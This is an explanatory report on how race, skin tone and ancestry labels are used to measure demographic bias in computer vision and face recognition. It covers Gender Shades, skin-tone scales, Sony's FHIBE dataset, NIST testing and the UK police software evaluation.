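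Alex Hanna and colleagues at Google replied in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*. They agreed that researchers accept race labels too readily, but called replacing them a "grave error". They argued that race affects how people sort and treat one another, so measuring something else sidesteps the problem. Groups based on where people live may also be of little use for studying policing or employment. And people would probably treat the new groups as races, as some customers of genetic ancestry tests already treat their results.

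They prefer that researchers state which dimension of race a label measures. Self-reported labels suit studies of disease rates, while observed labels suit studies of discrimination. An observed label based on appearance alone is appropriate for studying racial profiling, but one that also reflects accent or surname is better for studying discrimination at work or in housing.

The evidence from face datasets supports Benthall and Haynes's criticism of race labels more than their solution. Khan and Fu's classifiers disagreed often enough that "White" in one dataset can't be assumed to mean the same as "White" in another. But the solution depends on measuring segregation, which would be hard because photographs from the web rarely come with an address or a list of friends. The method might also take people's appearance from photographs, which would bring back many of the labelling problems.

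Even where such data exist, the groups could be wrong for the purpose. A Black surgeon in a mostly White suburb might be grouped with her neighbours, yet a police officer who stops her car will see a Black woman. BISG makes a similar error when it classifies high-earning Black loan applicants as White.

Hanna and colleagues have the better argument about studies of discrimination. FairFace's workers judged strangers from a photograph, much as a host on a rental website might judge a potential guest. An observed label is the right one for a study of such hosts, even if the guest would choose a different one.

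However, their advice assumes that a person has one observed race, and the evidence suggests that many people have several. The two annotators of the LAION images often saw different races in the same person. Besides knowing that a label is "observed", users therefore need to know who the observers were and how much they disagreed. Benthall and Haynes recommended recording who assigned each label, when and in what circumstances. CIRCSheets, a documentation form that Mickel designed, also covers the annotators' cultural backgrounds and how multiracial people are handled.

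Datasets could go further and include every vote. An analyst could then count a face with two votes for Latino and one for White as two thirds Latino and one third White, or check whether a product fails more often on faces that people disagree about. Three votes are too few to show how most people would see one face, but votes across thousands of faces would show which categories are unreliable.

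Neither side's proposal fits every test of a face recognition program, because the program responds to the image rather than to the race a bystander would see. If the program fails on dark skin in poor light, skin tone may be a more useful descriptor than race. Hanna and colleagues accept grouping people by physical features for such tests, as long as researchers don't treat those features as race. Kärkkäinen and Joo rejected skin tone for FairFace because it changes with the lighting and cannot distinguish East Asian faces from White ones.

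## Skin tone and ancestry in place of race in computer vision

Computer vision researchers who distrust race labels have mostly turned to skin tone and ancestry instead. A camera records skin tone, at least roughly, and people can report their own ancestry, so neither requires a stranger to guess someone's race from a photograph. Both have their own errors, however, and they can group the same people very differently.

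### Gender Shades and its retests

Skin tone came into wide use after *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labelled faces as male or female. The paper raised two objections to race labels. Black Americans have a wide range of skin colours, so a test on lighter-skinned Black people would reveal little about how a program performs on darker-skinned ones. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. Skin colour was more directly linked to the technology, because default camera settings tend to suit lighter skin, and a badly exposed face is harder to classify.

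In two existing test sets, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. The researchers merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker" because a rating from a photograph can easily be one type off.

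The table shows the share of each group that the programs misclassified.

| Program | Darker-skinned women (271) | Darker-skinned men (318) | Lighter-skinned women (296) | Lighter-skinned men (385) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The paper defines these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, meaning the share of "female" or "male" labels that were wrong. This seems to be a mistake, because the numbers fit a different measure, the share of women or men who were misclassified. If IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and 12.0% of the darker-skinned men, its error rate for all darker-skinned people would be 22.4%, which is the figure in the paper.

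In this test, 97% of the Europeans had lighter skin and 86% of the Africans had darker skin, so differences between the parliaments' photographs could have caused some of the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the 437 South Africans separately, because their portraits had consistent lighting and poses. Microsoft's program misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their true error rate could have been as high as 13%, still well below 24%.

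The South African result makes photo quality an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. But lighter- and darker-skinned South Africans may also differ in face shape and hairstyle, as Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged, so the result does not show that skin colour caused the errors. Face++ was as accurate for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men, so dark skin alone did not cause its errors.

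A follow-up, *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), tested the effect of skin colour more directly by changing it in photographs while keeping every other feature the same. The change had a minimal effect on the gender label. The original gap in accuracy probably came mostly from other features that correlate with skin colour, so correcting only the exposure of the photographs might have left most of the errors in place.

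In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions of the programs. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. Companies had known about the test set for months, so the lower error rates may overstate how much the programs improved on other faces.

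Smaller gaps appeared in a different task, finding faces in a picture. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) degraded images and measured how many more errors commercial programs made. The average error was 9.7% for darker skin types and 8.5% for lighter ones. Dim lighting increased errors for both groups.

### Scales and colour measurements

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick published his scale in 1975 to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. People with type I skin burn easily and do not tan, while those with type VI rarely burn. An annotator who assigns a type from a photograph is therefore guessing from colour how that person's skin reacts to the sun. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that three of the six types can apply to people perceived as White, which leaves few distinctions for everyone else. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites evidence that people,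 especially those with darker skin, find the scale less inclusive than the alternatives.

The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-shade scale to cover darker skin better and to separate skin tone from racial types. Google has promoted it for testing AI systems. The shades describe how skin looks rather than how it reacts to sunlight, but they are not a precise colour standard. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) points out that the reference colours were captured under uncalibrated lighting, and *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) notes complaints that colours on such scales are inconsistent, especially in print.

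#### The individual typology angle

Software can also calculate skin tone from the pixels. The usual measure is the individual typology angle (ITA), which uses a standard colour system called CIE Lab. In that system, L* is lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow.

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

A higher ITA means lighter skin. If a patch of skin has an L* of 65 and a b* of 18, its ITA is arctan(15/18) × 180/π = 39.8°. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) classified skin as light above 55°, medium from 30° to 55° and dark below 30°, so this patch would count as medium. If a dimmer photograph lowered L* to 60 and left b* unchanged, the ITA would be 29.1° and the same patch would count as dark.

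The formula leaves out a*, so it cannot distinguish redder skin from yellower skin. Researchers at Sony proposed in 2023 to record hue as well as lightness:

Hue = arctan(b* / a*) × 180/π

Suppose two people both have an L* of 65 and a b* of 18, but one has an a* of 10 and the other an a* of 18. They have the same ITA, but their hues are 61° and 45°, and the second person's skin is visibly redder. A test that sorted people only by ITA would put them in the same group, even if a program worked much better for one of them.

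Cabanas and colleagues tested a program that labels facial expressions, using two methods to group the faces by skin tone. The first used the individual typology angle (ITA). The second also divided people mainly by lightness, but used hue to move some brown-skinned faces into the dark group. When ITA defined the dark group, 83% of the faces in it that the program labelled surprised were correctly labelled, compared with 12% under the second method.

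That difference is large but unreliable. The second method classified only 52 of the 2,864 test faces as dark, an average of fewer than seven for each of the eight expressions. Cabanas and colleagues also had no independent measurement of anyone's skin, so they could not tell which method grouped people correctly. Their results do show that an auditor can get a very different answer by changing the skin measure.

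### How much ratings vary

People rating skin tone agree on roughly how dark someone is, but not on the exact shade. For *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) assembled 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people. One expert assigned each person a shade on the Monk scale, and two other annotators independently labelled 1,000 of the people, 100 for each shade. They had a ten-page protocol and reference images showing each shade in different lighting.

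Pairs of annotators chose the same shade 38.8% of the time and came within one shade 88% of the time. Random choices would match 10% of the time and come within one shade 28% of the time. The annotators did much better than chance, but they still differed by at least two shades about 12% of the time.

Whether disagreements about skin shade matter depends on how an analyst groups the shades. Merging them into "lighter" and "darker" removes most small disagreements, but not those near the boundary. *Gender Shades* compared mainly Nordic and African politicians, so relatively few people were near that boundary. The same split would be less reliable for a test in Brazil or India, where many more people have intermediate skin tones.

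Some datasets avoid disagreement by leaving out the difficult cases. *TrueSkin* (2025) used six annotators and kept only images on which at least four agreed. This makes the labels more consistent, but a product might fail most often on images like those the dataset excludes. The same concern applies to FairFace, which discarded disputed faces.

#### Lighting and cameras

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* reports that lighting, cameras and backgrounds can change a person's apparent skin tone by more than one shade on the Monk scale. In an extreme case, according to Matias and colleagues, intense light can make someone with the darkest shade, 10, look like a 3.

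Poor lighting seems to distort measurements of dark skin the most. *True to Tone?* (2026) measured ITA errors in virtual humans that software created from photographs. For the two lightest of six skin classes, the errors were similar under every lighting condition. For the darkest class, the median error rose from 11 under the best lighting to 54 under frontal lighting, and for the second darkest, it rose from 4 to 40.

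An audit that groups people by measured colour could therefore put many dark-skinned people in the wrong group. The program under test may also fail more often in bad lighting, so these people could have an unusually high error rate. That could make the measured gap between groups too large or too small.

People's own ratings of their skin tone often differ from measured ones too. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* compared the two for 45 participants, most of them between Monk shades 3 and 6, and attributed the differences partly to biases in human perception. The measurement could also be wrong, since it matched each person to photographs of the Monk shades.

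Matias and colleagues trained a classifier that estimates Monk shades about as consistently as people do. It came within one shade about 90% of the time, in an average that gave rarer shades more weight. They used it to examine popular face datasets and found that darker skin was underrepresented. They also explain that some earlier classifiers had nearly perfect reported accuracy because photographs of the same person appeared in both the training and test data, so the software could recognise the person without learning to judge skin tone.

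### FHIBE, a dataset without race labels

The most thorough attempt to replace race in face data is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI published in November 2025. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Everyone pictured gave consent and can withdraw it. Developers may use the images to test for bias or reduce it, but not to train ordinary models.

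Participants reported their ancestry by choosing one or more of Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. They could also choose from 22 subregions, such as Eastern Africa. Sony did not ask about race because it found no set of categories that people around the world would understand in the same way, and because some countries restrict the collection of racial data. Sony acknowledges that some people do not know their ancestry and that appearance may not reveal it.

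In the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain that participants also described their own skin and hair. For skin, they chose one of six colours that Sony had matched to the Fitzpatrick types, once for their natural skin tone and again for how it looked in each photograph. Quality checkers could add a different rating of apparent skin tone but could not overwrite the participant's answer.

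These colour choices were much less consistent than most other labels. When two of the companies that collected the data labelled the same 70 images, they agreed on apparent skin tone 55% of the time and on ancestry 99% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because checkers cannot judge ancestry from a photograph and probably repeated people's own answers, whereas they had to judge apparent skin tone afresh.

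#### Which errors the tests found

Xiang and colleagues ran existing models on eight tasks. Overall, people aged 18 to 29, those with lighter skin and those with Asian ancestry were more often in the groups with the best results, and older people, those with darker skin and those with African ancestry were more often in the groups with the worst. The pattern varied greatly between models, as illustrated by the following scores from the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, where 1 is a perfect score.

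| Group | Finding faces, MTCNN | Finding faces, RetinaFace | Finding people, Faster R-CNN | Matching faces, FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African ancestry | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Asian ancestry | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| European ancestry | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Darkest skin type | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Lightest skin type | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| People who use "she" | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
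| People who use "he" | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The face and person detection scores measure how many faces or people the model located, averaged over stricter and looser requirements for how closely its box must fit. The FaceNet score is the share of genuine matches the model accepted at a threshold that allowed false matches in 0.1% of comparisons. These models are several years old, so the results are better evidence of what FHIBE can detect than of how current products perform.

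MTCNN did worst for people with African ancestry, but Faster R-CNN did best for them. FaceNet scored highest for European ancestry but lowest for the lightest skin type, so using light skin as a substitute for European ancestry would have led to the wrong conclusion. However, the result for the lightest skin type is uncertain because it came from only 69 people.

FHIBE's other labels helped explain some gaps. RetinaFace detected women's faces more reliably than men's, partly because it had trouble with faces that had no visible hair and more of the men were bald. FaceNet had trouble matching photographs of women, partly because their hairstyles varied more from one photograph to the next. A model that identified parts of the face did worse for older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. Results broken down only by race or skin tone would not reveal these problems, which a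 developer could fix directly.

The labels also helped explain a conflict between datasets. On FHIBE, Faster R-CNN scored 0.92 for people with the darkest skin and 0.88 for those with the lightest. On FACET, an earlier dataset with Monk ratings, it scored 0.79 for the darkest and 0.81 for the lightest. Xiang and colleagues found that the model did better when more body parts were visible. Among FHIBE images with many visible parts, they found no significant difference by skin tone. The original gap therefore seems to have come largely from how people posed and what hid them from view.

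#### Combining the descriptors

Sorting people by both skin tone and ancestry showed larger gaps than sorting by either one alone. RetinaFace's median result was a third lower for men with type II skin and African ancestry than for women with type I skin and Asian ancestry. Skin tone alone would have put both groups near the light end of the scale.

Some of this increase is automatic, because Xiang and colleagues compared the best group with the worst, and dividing people into more and smaller groups makes extreme results more likely. They required at least ten people per group and corrected for the number of comparisons, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Some people recorded with unusual combinations of skin tone and ancestry may also have chosen the wrong skin colour, given how inconsistent those answers were.

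The researchers also tested two models that connect images with text. When asked what crime the person in a photograph had committed, BLIP-2 used words from a list of toxic terms more often for people with African or Asian ancestry and for those with darker skin. CLIP was more likely to associate people with African or Asian ancestry with rural settings. The CLIP result is weaker evidence of bias because FHIBE doesn't record whether a photograph was taken in the countryside, so some of the difference may reflect where the photographs were taken.

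#### What it cost and whom it leaves out

Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and about $450,000 more for quality checks, legal services and a data platform. It rejected many images for poor quality or problems with consent or copyright, so the total comes to about $74 for each image it kept. That figure excludes the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who spent at least part of their time on the project over two to three years.

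Good pay may also have attracted fraud. Sony removed 3,848 images because it suspected that someone other than the person pictured had submitted them. It then checked 400 of the remaining participants more closely and found photographs of 14 of them online, which suggests a rate of about 3.5%. If someone submits a stranger's photograph, the "self-reported" ancestry and skin tone are the submitter's guesses.

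The FHIBE dataset is also far from a balanced sample of the world. About 45% of the images came from Africa, 6% from North America and 4% from Europe. Participants had to pass an English test, and Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of four US states, including California and Texas. Good results on FHIBE would therefore be weak evidence of how well a product works for Black or Asian Americans.

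### What skin tone can and cannot replace

Skin tone is the best descriptor when a system fails because of how skin absorbs or reflects light. Pulse oximeters are an example from outside computer vision. They shine light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries, and pigment in the skin can interfere. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) examined hospital patients whose oximeters read between 92% and 96%, and found that about 12% of the Black patients and 4% of the White patients actually had oxygen levels below 88%.

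Race labels revealed that problem, but skin tone is better for testing a solution, because a light-skinned Black patient and a dark-skinned Indian patient may need different corrections from those their race labels suggest. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 150 people, using the Monk scale to recruit a range of skin tones and ITA to measure them. Its 2013 guidance had called for at least ten, including at least two with dark skin. The 2025 document was a draft for public comment, and such guidance is not binding even when final.

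Skin tone works less well when a program responds to the shape of a face. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, ran two emotion recognition models on FairFace and looked at people whom the models had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. Some of these people were actually smiling:

| Race according to FairFace's annotators | Share who were smiling |
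|---|---|
| White | 23.4% |
| Latino | 29.8% |
| Black | 33.0% |
| Indian | 35.2% |
| East Asian | 35.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% |

If skin colour were the main cause, the share should have been highest for Black faces and close to the White figure for light-skinned East Asian faces. Khan and Stinson also found more such errors for people with dark skin, so colour may still have contributed. A group whose members smile more often in FairFace would tend to have a higher share even if the models were equally accurate for everyone, which weakens the comparison.

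Sorting people only by skin tone can hide differences in error rates between ancestry groups. Suppose a phone's face unlock fails for 2% of 800 light-skinned people with European ancestry and 12% of 200 light-skinned people with East Asian ancestry. The failure rate for all 1,000 light-skinned people is 4%. If it is also 4% for dark-skinned people, a comparison by skin tone will show no gap.

Skin tone cannot stand in for race in a study of how people treat one another. An employer who rejects applicants because they are Black may do so after seeing a name or hearing an accent, without knowing how dark their skin is. A study of hiring discrimination would ideally record both race and skin tone, because employers may also treat darker-skinned Black applicants worse than lighter-skinned ones, which race labels alone would not show.

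### Is ancestry just race under another name?

Broad ancestry categories can bring back many of the problems of racial ones. Most people would probably expect "African", "Asian" and "European" to match "Black", "Asian" and "White", and FHIBE reports most of its results for continents. Its Asian category is broader than the one on US federal forms, since it covers everyone from Lebanon to Japan. For some people, the two systems differ considerably:

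| Person | 2024 US federal category | FHIBE ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanese American | Middle Eastern or North African | Asia |
| Egyptian American | Middle Eastern or North African | Africa |
| Indian American | Asian | Asia |
| Black American whose family has lived in Georgia for centuries | Black | Africa, the Americas or both |
| White South African immigrant with Dutch forebears | White | Europe, Africa or both |

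FHIBE's subregions could separate many of these groups, but participants didn't have to give one. When someone chose only "Africa", Xiang and colleagues counted that person in all five African subregions. A Nigerian who chose only "Africa" would affect the results for Northern and Eastern Africa too, which makes the subregions look more alike than they are. Leaving such people out of the subregional results would avoid this but would make the groups smaller.

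Ancestry still has advantages over the race labels in most face datasets. People report it themselves, can choose several answers, and do not have to fit one country's racial categories. But these advantages come mainly from how Sony collected the data, and a dataset with self-reported race could offer them too.

### Why companies may still need race labels

Anti-discrimination law gives companies a practical reason to keep using race labels. Major US laws on employment and credit list colour separately from race, so a worker can claim that a manager favoured lighter-skinned colleagues of the same race. But official reporting and audit rules generally use racial and ethnic categories. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for example, requires audits that compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, which an employer could not do with skin types alone.

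Converting error rates by skin type into error rates by race requires knowing the mix of skin types within each racial group. Suppose a video interview program fails to process 2% of applicants with lighter skin types and 6% of those with darker ones. If 30% of Black applicants have lighter skin types, the failure rate for Black applicants would be 4.8%. If 70% do, it would be 3.2%. The calculation also assumes that only skin tone affects the errors. An auditor who wants the failure rate for Black applicants would do better to ask applicants their race.

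## Ethnic groups in tests of face recognition

Face recognition programs decide whether two photographs show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka pointed out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) that people have often cited the results of *Gender Shades* as evidence against face recognition, although it did not test this task.

Testers use race labels to sort a face recognition program's errors into groups. The program usually neither receives nor produces such labels. Testers have based them on country of birth, police records and people's own answers, and the choice affects which differences in error rates they can find.

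### How a match is decided

The program first finds the face in each image. A neural network then turns each face into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for photographs of the same person. The program compares the two templates and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold chosen by the system's owner, the program reports a match (Grother, 2026, *Face Recognition*). Each developer has its own scale, and the score is not a probability, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the two images show the same person.

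A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a miss occurs when two photographs of one person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses.

In one-to-one verification, the program compares two images, such as a traveller's face and a passport photograph. In a one-to-many search, it looks for one face, called the probe, in a database. Searching is harder because every stored face is another chance for a false match. If the program falsely matches two strangers at a rate of FMR, and the database holds *N* faces, then for someone who is not in the database:

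Chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*

When the result is small, it is close to *N* × FMR. In Grother's example, a casino checks visitors against 500 known cheats with a program that falsely matches one pair of strangers in a million. About one innocent visitor in 2,000 will match a cheat, so a casino with 10,000 visitors a day can expect five false alarms daily.

Some programs do not follow this formula because they adjust each score to the rest of the database or use shortcuts that avoid comparing the probe with every face. A few keep their false alarm rate roughly constant as the database grows. Testers therefore have to measure searches separately. In a search, the false positive rate is the share of probes showing people outside the database for which the program returns a match.

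Police sometimes set no threshold and ask for a fixed number of faces, such as the 50 most similar. Every search for someone who is not in the database then returns 50 wrong people, so the false positive rate is 100% for every group. The outcome depends on the officers who review the list.

### Why one threshold gives groups different error rates

Suppose the similarity scores for pairs of strangers in one group follow a bell curve with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.60 is four standard deviations above the average, so about 3 pairs in 100,000 exceed it and become false matches. Suppose the average in another group is slightly higher, at 0.25, with the same standard deviation. The threshold is then only 3.5 standard deviations above the average, and about 23 pairs in 100,000 become false matches, roughly seven times as many.

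The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of face recognition, says such shifts can arise when developers train a program on too few faces from a group. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that they occur even with excellent photographs. Misses depend much more on the photography. A camera that underexposes dark skin, or points upward at a very tall person, can make two images of the same face look different. Skin tone may therefore be useful for studying misses, but it is less likely to explain false matches.

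In principle, an owner could set a higher threshold for groups with more false matches. But the person in the probe is usually unidentified, and guessing their race from the photograph would introduce all the errors of an inferred label.

Error rates also depend on how many people from each group are in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The program falsely matches one pair of women in 100,000 and one pair of men in 10 million, and never matches a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database returns a false match about 20% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man. This approximation multiplies the number of women or men in the database by the false match rate for that sex. With 80,000 women and 20,000 men, it gives 80% and 0.2%, so the gap grows from 25-fold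 to 400-fold without any change to the program.

### How NIST chooses its groups

For their 2019 study, Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from four US government collections. The police mugshots had a recorded race, but the visa, immigration and border photographs had only a country of birth. The researchers used 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where they thought country of birth was a reasonable stand-in for race.

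False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the immigration photographs, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This is good evidence that the gaps depend on how developers build a program and are not a fixed property of the faces.

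In the mugshots, American Indians had the most false matches. The researchers could not have found this result in the other three collections, which classified people by country of birth, because no country of birth identifies American Indians. NIST's current search tables, which cover people born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia, have the same limitation.

The two kinds of label were also attached to different sets of photographs, so their results are hard to compare. Black and White Americans had the lowest miss rates in the mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher miss rates in the border photographs. Grother and colleagues attributed this difference to image quality, because police use a standard set-up and border officers have less time and control.

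NIST merges countries within each region to get larger samples, but it does not merge East and South Asia into "Asia", because that would combine people who look too different. Separating groups within a country, such as Nigeria's Hausa and Yoruba, would require finer labels. NIST also excludes countries with high immigration, such as the United States, Britain and France, which makes country of birth a better guide to ancestry but leaves out many of the people on whom police use face recognition, including most Black Americans.

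### How far the gaps have narrowed

NIST's tables now let buyers compare algorithms, and they still show very large differences in error rates between groups. In its search tests, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database return a false match. In one example NIST highlights, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times as high as for Eastern European women. A much better algorithm keeps every group's rate to no more than three times the rate for Eastern European women.

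The first two figures partly reflect who is in the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Dividing each false positive rate by the number of women in that group gives an approximate rate per comparison. This reduces the gap for East Asian women from 200-fold to about 60-fold and increases the gap for West African women from 19-fold to about 50-fold. The calculation would be wrong for programs that don't compare the probe with every face. NIST also warns against applying its search results to other databases.

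Grouping results by region also hides differences by age and sex. In his June 2026 talk, Grother showed one-to-one results for a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics. Its threshold was meant to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. It falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

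Progress since 2019 is hard to measure because the tests and summary measures have changed. In 2022, NIST divided each verification algorithm's highest false match rate by a type of average across groups. The results ranged from just over 6 to more than 300, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. The verification tables divide people by five regions, five age bands and two sexes, for up to 50 groups, while the search tables have eight. The 2022 range therefore cannot be compared with the threefold gap in the later search results.

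NIST says some developers have addressed the gaps since 2019, but leading algorithms still generally make more errors on some groups than others. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that gaps persisted in the September 2026 verification results. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned supplier, announced in August that its search algorithm had come first in most of NIST's scenarios and was in the top tier for fairness in false positives. That is the company's own summary, but it fits NIST's finding that an algorithm can be accurate without large gaps.

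A few highly accurate search algorithms already had no detectable gaps in false positives between groups in 2019, so a careful buyer could find one then, as they can now. The greater danger is that an organisation keeps using an old algorithm after better ones appear, as happened in the United Kingdom.

### The UK test of police software

British police use face recognition to search about 19 million custody images (photographs taken when people were detained) in the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The image they search with, called the probe, is usually a still from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media account.

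The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind these searches, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. It used photographs of 401 volunteers, most from agencies for actors and extras and the rest from the police cadets. Some resembled custody images, and others were selfies or pictures taken indoors and outdoors with ordinary cameras and phones.

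The test database contained about 180,000 images, almost all of them real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police. The images were divided equally among White, Black and Asian men and women. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose reference photograph was in the database and 3,914 searches with the volunteer's reference photograph removed.

The volunteers defined their own ethnicity using the Metropolitan Police's codes. The laboratory combined codes such as Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi into "Asian", and Caribbean and African into "Black". The "Asian" results therefore cannot be compared directly with NIST's results for East Asia. The laboratory did not report separate results for the 24 volunteers in the "Mixed and Other" group.

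Without a threshold, the software ranked the correct person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. With a threshold of 0.9, it returned no false positives but missed 8% of the people it should have found. At 0.8 it missed 1% and had a false positive rate of 2.7%, and at 0.7 it missed 0.2% and had a false positive rate of 32.6%.

| Group | Volunteers | False positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.7 | Miss rate at 0.9 |
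|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 168 | 0.04% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Asian | 98 | 4.0% | 43.7% | 2.1% |
| Black | 111 | 5.5% | 51.0% | 13.1% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 14.9% | 7.9% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 48.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 71.6% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 26.8% | 17.0% |

#### What the "Black" average hides

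The widely quoted false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women at a threshold of 0.8 matches the original report. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so the combined figure of 5.5% is far from both rates. The test included only 60 Black women, so the 95% confidence interval for their rate is wide, from about 5% to 15%, but even the lower end is far above the rate for Black men.

The average also depends on how many women the laboratory recruited. Women made up just over half of the Black volunteers, but about 11% of the Black people arrested in the police data the laboratory cites. With that mix of men and women, the false positive rate for Black people would be 1.4%. The same adjustment would raise the rate for Asian people from 4.0% to 5.1%. Asian people would then have a higher rate than Black people, even though the software had made the same errors. The laboratory did not find the original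 difference between the two groups statistically significant, so neither order is certain.

Misses, by contrast, were more common among Black men (17.0%) than Black women (9.9%) at a threshold of 0.9, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A police force that raised the threshold to protect Black women from false matches could therefore create a different inequality, in which the software missed Black men most often. In a criminal investigation, a miss can benefit a guilty person and harm the victim. In a search for a missing person, it could harm that person.

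#### Who ends up on a suspect list

A false positive mainly affects the person in the database who wrongly becomes a possible suspect, not the unknown person in the probe. The two usually belong to the same demographic group. The laboratory therefore estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests, using a threshold of 0.7:

| Group | Share of arrests among these six groups | Share of top false candidates |
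|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of the false candidates was about nine times their share of arrests. But Asian men would make up far more of the false candidates than Black women, because police search for them more often. Officials who focus on the group with the highest error rate could overlook the group with more people affected.

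These shares would differ in the real database, which is unlikely to contain equal numbers from all six groups. It is also about 100 times as large as the test database. Suppose its make-up matched the arrest data, with about 190,000 images of Black women and 1.6 million of Black men. If false matches occurred only within each group, the formula for searches would give false positive rates of about 48% for Black women and 20% for Black men at a threshold of 0.8. Both rates would be much higher than in the test, but the gap would shrink from 25-fold to about 2.5-fold.

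That calculation is only rough, because the software may not follow the formula and police may use a different threshold. The test photographs were also generally of good quality. Grother has shown that very low-resolution images can produce false matches, so the real rates could be worse with blurred security footage.

### What the Home Office and police changed

The Home Office published the results on December 4, 2025, and acknowledged that, at the setting police used, the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". It had bought a replacement that, in independent tests, could run at settings with no significant demographic variation. This appears to be the Idemia algorithm that a second Home Office *Summary* (2025), published the same day, describes as intended for a new national face-matching service.

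Police forces reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the software. It expected the inspection to begin by the end of March 2026 and the new algorithm to undergo operational testing early that year. The 2025 laboratory results are encouraging, but only results from real searches could show whether the new algorithm has removed the gaps in police work by late 2026.

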